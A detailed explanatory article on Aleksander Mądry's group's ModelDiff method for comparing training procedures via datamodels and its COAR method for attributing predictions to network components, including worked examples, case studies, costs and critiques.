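# ModelDiff and COAR: Aleksander Mądry's methods for comparing training procedures and attributing predictions to model components

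## Background: the idea that ModelDiff and COAR share

ModelDiff is a method for comparing the procedures used to train machine-learning models. For example, someone could train an image classifier twice on the same photographs, once with random crops and flips and once without, and use ModelDiff to look for differences in what the two models learned. COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", estimates how much each internal part of a single trained model contributes to a given prediction.

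Accuracy scores don't answer either question. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Hermann and colleagues that classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varied significantly in shape bias even though their accuracies differed by less than 1%. Shape bias is the tendency to classify an object by its outline more than by its texture.

Both methods come from Aleksander Mądry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Harshay Shah is the first author of both papers. He wrote the ModelDiff paper with Sung Min Park, Andrew Ilyas and Mądry. Two years later, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR. Shah also presented the earlier work as an MIT thesis, *ModelDiff* (2025), with Mądry as his advisor. Fortune (2025) describes Mądry as OpenAI's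 previous head of preparedness. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported in October that he had resigned from the company in May 2026 and was returning to work there with the scientist Jakub Pachocki.

### Margins and counterfactuals

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. A neural network does this through many arithmetic operations. During training, an optimiser changes the adjustable numbers in those operations in small steps so that the network's labels for the training examples come closer to the right ones. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. It consists of the architecture, the optimiser, the data augmentation (random changes to the training inputs, such as crops and flips) and the settings.

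For every possible class the network computes a raw score, or logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Both papers mostly track a single number, the correct-class margin:

$$\text{margin} = (\text{logit of the right class}) - (\text{highest logit of a wrong class}).$$

If a model scores a photograph of a cat 3.1 for "cat", 2.4 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.7. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. This use of the margin comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. They also considered recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but that discards how confident the model was, and their fitting method, least-squares regression, is poorly suited to an outcome with only two values.

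A counterfactual is the output a model would give after a stated change to its training data, its input or its parts. One example is the margin a model would have on a cat photograph if forty particular photographs were removed from its training data. Researchers can measure this by retraining the model without those photographs, but they cannot do so for every possible subset of the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and therefore $2^{50{,}000}$ subsets. Researchers can instead run a sample of the experiments and fit a simpler function that predicts the results of the others. This function is called a surrogate, and a linear surrogate is a weighted sum.

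### The shared recipe, worked through with datamodels

The procedure behind both methods goes like this:

1. Choose the units to vary, for instance training examples or parts of a network.
2. Draw many random subsets of the units, and in each trial take the units outside the subset out of play.
3. Record the output of interest, usually the correct-class margin on one example.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this output from the list of units present.
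5. Test the weighted sum on new subsets that played no part in the fitting.

Datamodels are this recipe with training examples as the units. Write $S$ for a training set of $d$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_d$, and fix one test example $x$. For any subset $S'$ of the training set, let $f(x; S')$ be the margin on $x$ after training a model on $S'$. The datamodel for $x$ is the function

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j \, \mathbf{1}[z_j \in S'],$$

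where $\mathbf{1}[z_j \in S']$ equals 1 if example $z_j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The constant $\theta_0$ is the bias, and $\theta_j$ is the weight of training example $j$. What the training images show does not enter the formula at all, only whether each one is there.

In a toy case with three training images, a bias of 0.1 and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the predicted margin with all three images present is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Removing the first image lowers the prediction to 0.2. Removing only the third raises it to 0.8, because training on that image pushes models towards a wrong answer on $x$. Removing the first two brings the prediction to zero, the border between right and wrong. Removing any group of images lowers the prediction by the sum of their weights.

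To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing a fixed fraction of the training set, train a network on each, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(g(S_i) - f(x; S_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the regression. The second penalizes non-zero weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. This reflects a guess that the prediction on one photograph depends on only some of the 50,000 training images. A separate set of trained models is used to choose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), a fit to 300,000 trained networks had a larger error on new subsets than a fit to 10,000 networks with the best $\lambda$.

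Training those 300,000 networks takes most of the method's computation. Each network trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, which took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors could train about 40,000 networks a day, so training all of them would take about a week. The same networks can be used for every test example, because one can run each network on all the test images and record all the margins. Only the regression has to be done separately for each image.

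Training on random subsets can reveal influence that removing training images one at a time misses. Suppose a test photograph has two near-identical copies in the training set, and the margin is 0.7 if at least one copy is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero. If each copy is instead included with probability one half, a least-squares fit gives each a weight of 0.35. The fit correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the margin by 0.7, but it wrongly predicts a drop of 0.35 from removing just one, because a weighted sum cannot represent the fact that one copy is enough.

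The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. In the same example, if each copy appears with probability one tenth, its weight rises to 0.63, since the other copy is rarely there to make up for its absence. A similar effect appears in real data. For one CIFAR-10 image, datamodels from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates that datamodels from 50% subsets missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets reveal relationships driven by larger groups of training images. For this reason, they estimated datamodels at several subset sizes, and found that each size worked better for some counterfactuals than for others.

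A weighted sum might not have approximated a process as complex as training a neural network. To check, Ilyas and colleagues took new random subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margin with the datamodel's prediction. They averaged because training is partly random, so two networks with the same recipe and data can differ on a given photograph. The correlation was above 0.99. In a harder test, they removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen deliberately, for instance by their datamodel weights or by their similarity to the test image. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the actual effects, so it can be high even if every predicted effect is a third too large.

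The researchers also used datamodels to make predictions they could test by retraining. They estimated that, for about half of 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, removing a specific set of at most 250 training images would make networks misclassify the test image on average. For more than 90% of the 300, they removed the training images identified for that test image, retrained, and confirmed the misclassification. Removing 40 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images, while the estimate from the best competing method was above 600.

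ModelDiff fits datamodels for two learning algorithms and compares the datamodels' weights. COAR also uses regression, but applies it to components of one trained network, such as convolution filters or attention heads, instead of training examples. Each trial is far faster because COAR switches components off and reruns the network without retraining it.

### Attribution to inputs, to training data and to components

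Attribution means dividing responsibility for an output among a set of units, and researchers have developed it separately for input features, training data and model components. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these three kinds of attribution differ much more in what they vary than in technique. All three use direct perturbation, gradients (the sensitivity of the output to very small changes) and linear approximation. Under linear approximation, Zhang and colleagues group datamodels and COAR with LIME, an older method that hides random parts of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results.

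| Attribution to | Question | One trial | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which parts of this photograph or text drive the output? | Hide parts of the input and run the model | LIME |
| Training data | Which training examples push models towards or away from this output? | Train a new model on a subset | Datamodels |
| Components | Which internal parts of this model contribute to the output? | Switch parts off and run the model | COAR |

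The choice of method usually depends on the question. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf and the snow in the background may be the cause, attribution to inputs is the natural place to start. If the cause may be mislabelled or duplicated training photographs, attribution to training data is the way to find them, though it requires access to those photographs and the means to retrain the model. Attribution to components needs only the trained model and some examples to run through it, and it suits someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing those components.

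Attributing predictions to training data suits a comparison of two learning algorithms better than attributing them to model components. Networks with different architectures have no components in common, and even networks with the same architecture may use filter number 12 for different things. But both algorithms can be trained on the same data. Shah and colleagues emphasize in the ModelDiff paper that weight number 12 in a datamodel always belongs to training image number 12, whatever the model, so datamodels for a neural network and a decision tree can be compared directly. This independence from any particular model also makes datamodels unsuitable for COAR's question, because they describe what a learning algorithm tends to produce over many training runs, while someone using COAR may care about only one network.

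The three kinds of attribution can also lead to different conclusions about the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues imagine a case where attribution to inputs gives no sign that a model uses sensitive features, but attribution to components finds a group of neurons that encode a biased pattern. They also report a view opposed to their own, that the three fields have done well separately and would continue to. On this view, for example, attribution to training data is most naturally compared with other ways of selecting data, and attribution to components with methods for pruning networks. Neither ModelDiff nor COAR depends on which view is right. Because they share a recipe, they also share some weaknesses, mainly the computation needed to run enough trials and the inability of a weighted sum to represent units that can substitute for one another.

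### Prediction as a standard of understanding

In the COAR paper, Shah and colleagues look for a simple function that describes how a network's components produce a prediction. Writing out the network's full computation would also describe this, but they call that answer "correct but not satisfying" because it leaves the reader with the same complexity that prompted the question. They judge the simple function by whether it can estimate how the prediction would change if some components were switched off. Datamodels meet the same standard for training data.

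Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, aims instead to describe what a part of a network does in human terms, for example that a certain neuron detects curves. Its researchers also intervene on networks, often by switching off or replacing the parts they are studying, so the disagreement is about what counts as a finished explanation. A COAR score of 0.5 for a filter means that switching the filter off should lower the margin by about 0.5. The score doesn't show whether the filter responds to fur, to the colour orange or to something that has no name.

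Prediction is a useful test of an explanation because a predicted margin can be checked against the measured one. A person can look at the images that most excite a neuron, name what they have in common, and still be wrong about what the neuron contributes. The COAR paper cites several studies that question the reliability of such methods. Testing predictions also works for every component at once, without first guessing which behaviour to look for.

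The argument for studying a model's mechanism is that understanding it can help predict behavior in a wider range of situations. Good predictions on random subsets are evidence about other random subsets of about the same size, but they are weaker evidence about interventions less like those in the fitting data. Someone who knows that a filter responds to fur has some idea of what it will do on a new kind of animal, while someone who has only its scores on old photographs has to run the experiment. Shah and colleagues present COAR as complementary to mechanistic work. This seems right, because accurate prediction is the relevant test for a reader who wants to know what will happen when certain components are turned off, but only a start for one who wants to know why.

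ModelDiff sits somewhere between the two. Its calculations identify groups of test images for which two learning algorithms rely on different training data. To explain the difference, a person has to look at a group, guess the feature its images share (a spider's web, in one case), and add that feature to other images to test whether it changes the predictions of models trained with one algorithm but not the other.

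## Comparing two training procedures with ModelDiff

ModelDiff looks for changes to the input that affect models trained with one procedure more than models trained with another. Shah and colleagues call these changes distinguishing transformations. For example, laying a faint spider's web over photographs makes classifiers trained with random crops and flips more confident that the picture shows a spider, but hardly affects classifiers trained without them. There are too many possible transformations to try them all, so ModelDiff uses the training data to suggest which to test.

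### What counts as a difference

Take two learning algorithms, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and apply both to the same training set. Let $L_1(x, c)$ be the score that a model trained with $A_1$ gives to label $c$ on input $x$, for instance its confidence in that label, and let $L_2(x, c)$ be the same score under $A_2$. A function $F$ that alters inputs is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distinguishing transformation if, for some label $c$,

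$$\mathbb{E}[L_1(F(x), c) - L_1(x, c)] \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[L_2(F(x), c) - L_2(x, c)] \le \varepsilon.$$

The average effect of $F$ must be at least $\delta$ under $A_1$ and at most $\varepsilon$ under $A_2$. The definition is only interesting when $\delta$ is well above $\varepsilon$. The label $c$ need not be correct for the image, so the web can also be added to photographs of bears and foxes. If adding it raises average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points under $A_1$ and by 1 point under $A_2$, it qualifies with $\delta = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

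The averages run over inputs and the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A difference between one network from $A_1$ and one from $A_2$ might come from this randomness rather than from the algorithms. Shah and colleagues therefore compare model classes, meaning the distribution of models that each algorithm produces.

Some transformations satisfy the definition but are uninformative, such as an imperceptible pixel pattern computed to fool one class of models. Shah and colleagues therefore want transformations that add a feature that occurs naturally in the data and is meaningful to people. No formula captures whether a feature is meaningful, so part of the method relies on human judgment.

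### From datamodels to a feature one can test

ModelDiff starts by fitting a datamodel for every test image under each algorithm and dividing each datamodel by its length. Only the direction of the vector then matters, that is, which training images count and in what proportion. For test image $i$, with datamodels $\theta_i^{(1)}$ and $\theta_i^{(2)}$ of length 1, the residual datamodel is

$$\theta_i^{(1 \setminus 2)} = \theta_i^{(1)} - \bigl(\theta_i^{(1)} \cdot \theta_i^{(2)}\bigr)\,\theta_i^{(2)}.$$

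Suppose there are three training images, and the datamodels are (0.8, 0.6, 0) under $A_1$ and (1, 0, 0) under $A_2$. Their dot product is 0.8, so the residual is (0.8, 0.6, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0). Both algorithms rely on the first training image, and only $A_1$ relies on the second.

Some residuals are harder to interpret. The residual of $A_2$'s datamodel relative to $A_1$'s is (1, 0, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.36, −0.48, 0). The first entry is positive although both algorithms use that image, and the second is negative although $A_2$ ignores it. Because a residual describes how one pattern of reliance differs from another, the original datamodel is the better place to check whether an algorithm uses a particular image.

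ModelDiff then applies principal component analysis to the residuals of all the test images to find a few directions $u_1, \dots, u_\ell$ along which the residuals vary most. Each direction is a list of weights on the training images. A direction might, for example, put large weights on training photographs that contain webs. For each direction, the test images whose residuals align with it most closely form a distinguishing subpopulation.

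A person then looks at the subpopulation and guesses what its images share. Because most of the images usually belong to one class, it helps to compare them with random images of that class. In one group, for example, the spiders all had webs behind them, unlike the random spiders. Shah and colleagues also look for training images that matter to the group under one algorithm but not the other. For each training image, they add up the absolute datamodel weights over the group under each algorithm, then take the difference between the two sums.

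Shah and colleagues also used CLIP to find candidate features. CLIP maps images and text into a shared space where matching ones lie close together. For each of about 20,000 common English words, they measured how much closer the word was to the images in the group than to the dataset as a whole, and kept the words with the largest difference. For one group, these words were "yellow", "canary" and "lemon".

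Finally, the researchers add the suspected feature to test images and measure the change in confidence, averaged over all test images and 500 models per algorithm.

### Why datamodels line up

The subtraction in the residual makes sense only because each datamodel entry corresponds to the same training image under both algorithms. A network's activations have no such fixed order. Swapping two filters in a layer, along with the connections that take their outputs, reorders the activations without changing the function the network computes. Separately trained networks can differ by any number of such swaps, and by more complicated changes.

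Researchers who compare networks by their activations have to work around this. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of units that match best across two networks, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each network treats as similar. These methods usually produce a single similarity score, and Shah and colleagues cite evidence that such scores do not always track differences in behaviour.

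Datamodels can also provide an overall score of how similar two training algorithms are, which is the average cosine similarity between their datamodels. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, a pre-trained ResNet-50 was more similar by this score to a pre-trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, than to a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. In this comparison, pre-training affected how the models used their training data more than network size did.

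### What Proposition 1 proves

Shah and colleagues check each direction $u$ by asking how much it matters under each algorithm. Write $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ for the matrices whose rows are the datamodels of all the test images, and define

$$\Delta(u) = \|\Theta^{(1)}u\|^2 - \|\Theta^{(2)}u\|^2.$$

A large positive $\Delta(u)$ means that $u$ explains much more of the variation in the datamodels of $A_1$ than in those of $A_2$. Proposition 1 connects $\Delta(u)$ to the models' behaviour. If random training subsets include each image with probability 1/2, changing that probability to $(1 + u_i)/2$ for each image $i$ can change the expected output on a test image. The square of this change is the test image's sensitivity. If the datamodels predict the outputs exactly, $\Delta(u)$ equals the total sensitivity under $A_1$ minus the total under $A_2$.

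The printed proof omits a factor of 1/4. Changing the probabilities this way shifts each one by $u_i/2$, so under exact linearity the expected output changes by $(\theta \cdot u)/2$. The square of this change is $(\theta \cdot u)^2/4$, but the proof has $(\theta \cdot u)^2$. In the example above, with $u = (0, 1, 0)$, the second image goes from being present half the time to always being present. The expected output under $A_1$ rises by 0.3, so the sensitivity is 0.09, whereas $\Delta(u)$ is 0.36. The correct difference in sensitivity is therefore $\Delta(u)/4$. The missing factor changes neither the sign nor the ranking of directions, so it doesn't affect the case studies.

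The proposition's assumptions matter more. Datamodels fit well but not exactly, and dividing them by their lengths means they predict each test image's output only up to a scale that differs from image to image. More importantly, the proposition concerns changes to the training set. It does not show that adding a web or a yellow patch to an input image will have any effect, so the test on altered images is still necessary.

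### Three case studies

The first study used Living17, a set of 88,400 training photographs of 17 kinds of organism. ResNet-18 classifiers trained with random crops and flips reached 89.2% accuracy, and those trained without them reached 81.9%. The second used Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the labels "waterbird" and "landbird". ResNet-50 models that had first trained on ImageNet reached 89.1%, against 63.6% for models trained from scratch. (The main text of the preprint has 63.9% for the latter, which the appendix lists as the pre-trained models' accuracy on their worst group of images.)

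The third study varied the learning rate and batch size of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on CIFAR-10. SGD adjusts a network using a small random batch of images at a time, and combining a higher learning rate with smaller batches makes training noisier. ResNet-9 models trained with high noise (learning rate 0.1, batch size 256) reached 93.3% accuracy, and those trained with low noise (learning rate 0.02, batch size 1,024) reached 89.5%.

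| Dataset | Feature added, and label | Strength | More affected models | Less affected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Spider web, "spider" | 30% opacity | With augmentation: +11 | Without: +1 |
| Living17 | Yellow polka dots, "salamander" | 30% opacity | With augmentation: +14 | Without: +2 |
| Waterbirds | Yellow square, "landbird" | 40 pixels | From scratch: +12 | Pre-trained: a fall |
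| Waterbirds | Human face in background, "landbird" | Highest over the sizes tried | Pre-trained: up to +4 | From scratch: no significant change |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-and-white patch, "dog" | 6 pixels | Low noise: +14 | High noise: +9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two bright rectangles, "truck" | 8 pixels | Low noise: +7 | High noise: +2 |

The changes are in percentage points of average confidence and come from the main text of the 2022 preprint; Shah and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. In all six cases the gap widened as the feature became larger or more opaque, so a change is hard to interpret without the feature's size or opacity. This is probably why the preprint has several values for the same test. For the web, the introduction has +15 against +1 and a caption has +13 against +1, both without stating the opacity. For the black-and-white patch,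 a caption has +11 against +8, and for the rectangles, +5.5 against +1.5. The same models react more in all these versions. However, one caption in the appendix describes the high-noise CIFAR-10 models as more sensitive, which contradicts the main text and looks like a mistake.

The spider web is the most convincing case. Its effect is about ten times larger in models trained with augmentation, plausibly because a random crop may remove the spider and leave only the web, still labeled "spider". In the appendix, models trained with tighter crops reacted more strongly to the web, which supports this explanation, although a caption again states the reverse. Augmentation raised accuracy by seven points but also made the models depend more on a background object, which accuracy alone would not show.

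The dog result is the weakest. Both classes of models react to the patch, so it qualifies as a distinguishing transformation only if one allows an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.09. The patch is also ambiguous. The main text presents it as a black-and-white texture, but according to the appendix it loosely resembles a dog's nose, and the models may have responded to that resemblance.

The measured differences between the classes of models are real, but the experimental design does not quite support attributing them to pre-training or to noise alone. Shah and colleagues describe the two Waterbirds algorithms as identical apart from pre-training, yet the appendix lists a fixed learning rate of 0.005 for one and a rate that starts at 0.01 and falls for the other. The two CIFAR-10 algorithms also follow different learning-rate schedules.

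To test whether these differences could be found just by looking at images on which the two algorithms disagree, Shah and colleagues removed every test image on which the algorithms' most common predictions differed, then ran ModelDiff again. The new directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with the old ones on Living17 and CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds, the similarity was 0.977 for the yellow direction and 0.740 for the faces direction. ModelDiff thus finds differences that a comparison of predicted labels would miss. A simpler method that compares confidence might also find them, since two models can predict the same label with very different confidence.

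### The cost, and cheaper estimates

Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per algorithm for Living17 (240,000 in total) and 50,000 per algorithm for each of the other two datasets.

On Waterbirds, datamodels estimated from 5,000 models instead of 50,000 had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals, and their main directions explained about as much variance. This is encouraging, but Waterbirds has by far the fewest training images of the three datasets, and ModelDiff works with residuals, which are more sensitive to estimation error than whole datamodels. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$. The residual in the worked example has length 0.6, so for a single test image the estimation error could be nearly as large as the difference being measured. Principal component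 analysis over thousands of images should average out much of this error. A good control would be to run ModelDiff on two independent sets of models trained with the same algorithm, where any direction it finds must be noise.

ModelDiff needs only the datamodel weights, however they are estimated, so an estimator that uses less compute could replace the regression. The best known is TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. It approximates a trained network by a linear model, compresses the gradients with a random projection and averages the results over a few networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe TRAK as comparable in quality to datamodels while using much less compute.

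*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. Its bound on the linear approximation error is of the same order as the true influence, so TRAK can rank training images in the wrong order. But TRAK still clearly separates images with a strong influence from those with a weak one. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which does not hold for networks like those in the case studies. If the result carries over, TRAK should be good at finding the handful of images that matter most to a prediction. Its suitability for ModelDiff is less clear, because ModelDiff subtracts one whole vector from another, and the estimator's errors could appear as differences between the algorithms.

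MAGIC, a more exact method published by Ilyas and Engstrom in 2025, differentiates a prediction backwards through the entire training run. It predicts the effect of removing training data almost perfectly, but every prediction needs a separate replay of training, which takes about as much compute as training itself. A full comparison on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take 10,000 replays per algorithm, which is not dramatically less compute than 50,000 training runs on half the data.

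Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of replays. One replay can return the influences for a weighted combination of many predictions, so they choose a few informative combinations and estimate each prediction's influences from those. Their two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, outperformed the available alternatives on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model. The method holds all training randomness fixed and so describes only one run, which means that using it in ModelDiff to compare classes of models would require repeating it over several runs. It also discards whatever lies outside the measured combinations, so ModelDiff might miss a feature that affects only a few test images, such as a web.

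Better estimators do not remove the difficulty that datamodels have with duplicates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, an October 2026 benchmark for language models, changes one property of the training text at a time and reports that redundant and distracting documents lower attribution performance.

### What ModelDiff can miss

A person may name the wrong feature. CLIP's top suggestion for the group with human faces was "florists", and someone who trusted it would have pasted flowers into the test images. The test on altered images rules out features that have no effect, but it doesn't show when a guess is only partly right. A yellow square may raise confidence in "landbird" even if the images in the group share something more specific, such as the shape of a yellow bird. Squares in other colours would help show how much of the effect is due to yellow.

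Many differences also go untested. In all three studies, each of the first hundred directions explained more variance under the algorithm it was supposed to characterise than under the other. Shah and colleagues turned only two directions per study into transformations, such as the second and fifth for augmentation on Living17. The others may reflect features that are harder to name or to paste into a photograph. Finding only a few confirmed differences is therefore not evidence that two algorithms are otherwise alike.

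The method is also limited to the training set that the two algorithms share. In the Waterbirds study, datamodels assign weights to the 4,795 bird images but not to the ImageNet photographs used in pre-training. They show that pre-trained models make more use of bird images with people in the background, but they cannot trace this difference to particular ImageNet photographs.

### Later methods for comparing models

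Most recent work on comparing models concerns language models, and in particular what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) changes. It is called model diffing, after the "diffs" programmers use to review changes to code. According to the wiki entry *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term, and the ModelDiff paper is an example of a similar technique. Barez and colleagues define model diffing as identifying differences in features or circuits between two models. This is narrower than the aim of ModelDiff, which does not examine a model's internals.

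The main tools learn a dictionary, which is a long list of directions in a model's activations. These directions are called features, and many turn out to have a recognisable meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and see which features become more active after fine-tuning, or train one directly on the difference between the two models' activations. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models, with a separate version of each feature for each model. If a feature's version in the base model is close to zero, fine-tuning appears to have added it. Crosscoders also work when the two models have different architectures.

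These methods need access to both models' activations and enough text to run through them, but they don't require retraining or knowledge of the training data. This is decisive for language models, because training one 50,000 times is impractical. But the methods compare two particular models, so they can't separate the effect of a training procedure from random variation between runs unless researchers repeat the analysis on models from several runs.

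The best-known artefact of crosscoders is a feature that seems to belong to only one model when both have it. Crosscoders are usually trained with a penalty on the total activity of the features, which can push a feature's base-model version to zero even though the base model has the feature. Barez and colleagues report that keeping only the most active features instead reduces the problem. But fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. In preliminary work at Anthropic, described in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model, which are the ones a comparison is meant to identify, tend to be active on many inputs and respond to several unrelated things, making them hard to interpret.

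The post *building and evaluating model diffing agents* notes that most model diffing so far has relied on access to the models' internals. When only the outputs are available, a language model can read the two models' answers to the same prompts and propose differences in behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, this does about as well on many measures as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions are more abstract. However, it misses any difference that the prompts don't bring out.

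Barez and colleagues recommend treating a feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test further. ModelDiff already treats its subpopulations this way, and its last step would improve the other methods too. That step would involve changing the input, or the feature itself, and measuring whether only one model's behavior changes. Scores for individual components might also help compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, since their components still correspond one to one.

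## Attributing a prediction to a model's components with COAR

COAR applies the recipe behind datamodels to one trained network, ablating (switching off) random sets of its components instead of leaving out training examples.

### What a component score means

Shah and colleagues start from a task they call component modelling, which is to predict a network's output on one example after any given set of its components is ablated. They treat the network as a graph of small functions and call each function with trainable weights a component. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, a component could be an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another), a whole block of heads or a single weight.

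Write $z$ for the example, $C'$ for the set of ablated components and $f(z, C')$ for the resulting output. A component model is any simple function that estimates $f(z, C')$ from the list of components still on. COAR uses the linear case, component attribution:

$$f(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{c_j \notin C'} w_j.$$

Here $w_j$ is the score of component $c_j$ on this example, and $b$ is a constant. The sum runs over the components that are not ablated, so a component's score is the estimated amount that keeping it adds to the margin. Ablating a filter with a score of −0.3 should therefore raise the margin by 0.3.

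This sign is easy to get wrong, partly because the papers are inconsistent about it. Leave-one-out, one of the methods they compare with COAR, ablates each component alone and uses the change in output as its score. The printed formula subtracts the intact output from the ablated one, so a helpful component gets a negative score. Summing these scores over the components kept would move predictions in the wrong direction. The reported correlations are positive, so the actual calculation presumably reversed the sign. In the conference version, Shah and colleagues also print a symbol in the regression formula that would normally mark the ablated components with a 1, which would reverse the sign of every COAR score. Anyone using an implementation can check the sign by ablating a few components with strongly negative scores and seeing whether the margin rises.

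### The procedure and its choices

1. Choose the components. Smaller components give a more detailed account but need more trials.
2. Choose the output to predict. For most classifiers this is the correct-class margin. For a model that can find several conditions in one chest X-ray, Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart, and for text they averaged the margin over all the tokens (words or pieces of words).
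3. Choose how to ablate. The standard choice is to set a component's weights to zero.
4. Choose the ablation fraction and draw many random subsets that each contain this share of the components.

The remaining steps follow the shared recipe. COAR runs the network once with each subset ablated, fits the scores and the constant by least squares, and checks the predictions on new subsets.

The fraction of components ablated must be small enough that the network still works and resembles the one under study, but large enough to change the outputs, since otherwise there is little to fit. To choose it, Shah and colleagues looked at how much accuracy the ablated networks kept and how well their margins correlated with the original margins. Ablating 15% of the components caused a large drop in accuracy in ResNets, which are built from convolution filters, but not in a vision transformer, so a fraction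 that suits one architecture may not suit another.

### Two filters that can replace each other

Suppose filters A and B detect the same feature, and the margin is 2 if at least one of them is on and −1 if both are off. As with the duplicate training photographs, removing either filter alone doesn't change the margin, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero.

Now ablate each filter independently with probability $p$. When A is on, the margin is always 2. When A is off, the margin is 2 with probability $1-p$ and −1 with probability $p$, which averages $2 - 3p$. Least squares gives A the difference between these averages, so its score is $3p$, and the same holds for B. Each filter scores 1.5 if $p$ is one half, but only 0.15 if $p$ is 5%. (COAR ablates a fixed share of the components instead of deciding on each one separately, but with thousands of components this makes almost no difference.)

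| Filters on | Actual margin | Predicted, fitted at 50% | Predicted, fitted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2.75 | 2.01 |
| One | 2 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.25 | 1.71 |

Both fits are valid. A score estimates the average effect of keeping a component while a certain share of the others is off, and at 5% the other filter is nearly always on to compensate. But the 5% fit predicts a margin of 1.71 when both filters are switched off, and the actual margin is −1. Scores therefore mean little without the ablation fraction used to fit them, and scores from different fractions are not comparable. The fraction should also suit the intended intervention. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores for one ResNet-50 at both 5% and 10%, the 5% scores predicted the effects of small ablations better, while the 10% scores were better for large ones.

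In this example, testing on new subsets would reveal the problem. The correlation between predictions and outcomes would be 0.82 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.31 when $p$ is 5%. In a real network with thousands of other components, one badly modelled pair would hardly affect the correlation.

### How accurate the predictions are

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers and two language models. GPT-2 predicted the next token in short synthetic stories, and Phi-2 answered yes-or-no questions about a passage.

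| Model and data | Components | Trials | Ablated | COAR | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, TinyStories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 | Not reported |
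| Phi-2, BoolQ | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 | Not reported |

The last two columns show the correlation between predicted and measured outputs on new subsets, averaged over examples. COAR's lead is large on the ResNets and modest on the vision transformer. An approximation to leave-one-out that needs less compute multiplies each component's gradient by the change that ablation makes to its weights. Its correlation was 0.17 on the ResNet-50 and 0.54 on the vision transformer. Two older measures of a neuron's importance had correlations close to zero on the ResNet-50, but neither was designed to predict the effects of ablation.

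COAR becomes less accurate when the test subsets are larger than those used for fitting. On CIFAR-10, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and then 0.68 as the ablated share rose from 10% to 12.5% and then 15%. Shah and colleagues call this decline graceful, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but generous for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where doubling the share from 5% to 10% lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48. Leave-one-out did worse, falling from 0.34 to 0.10.

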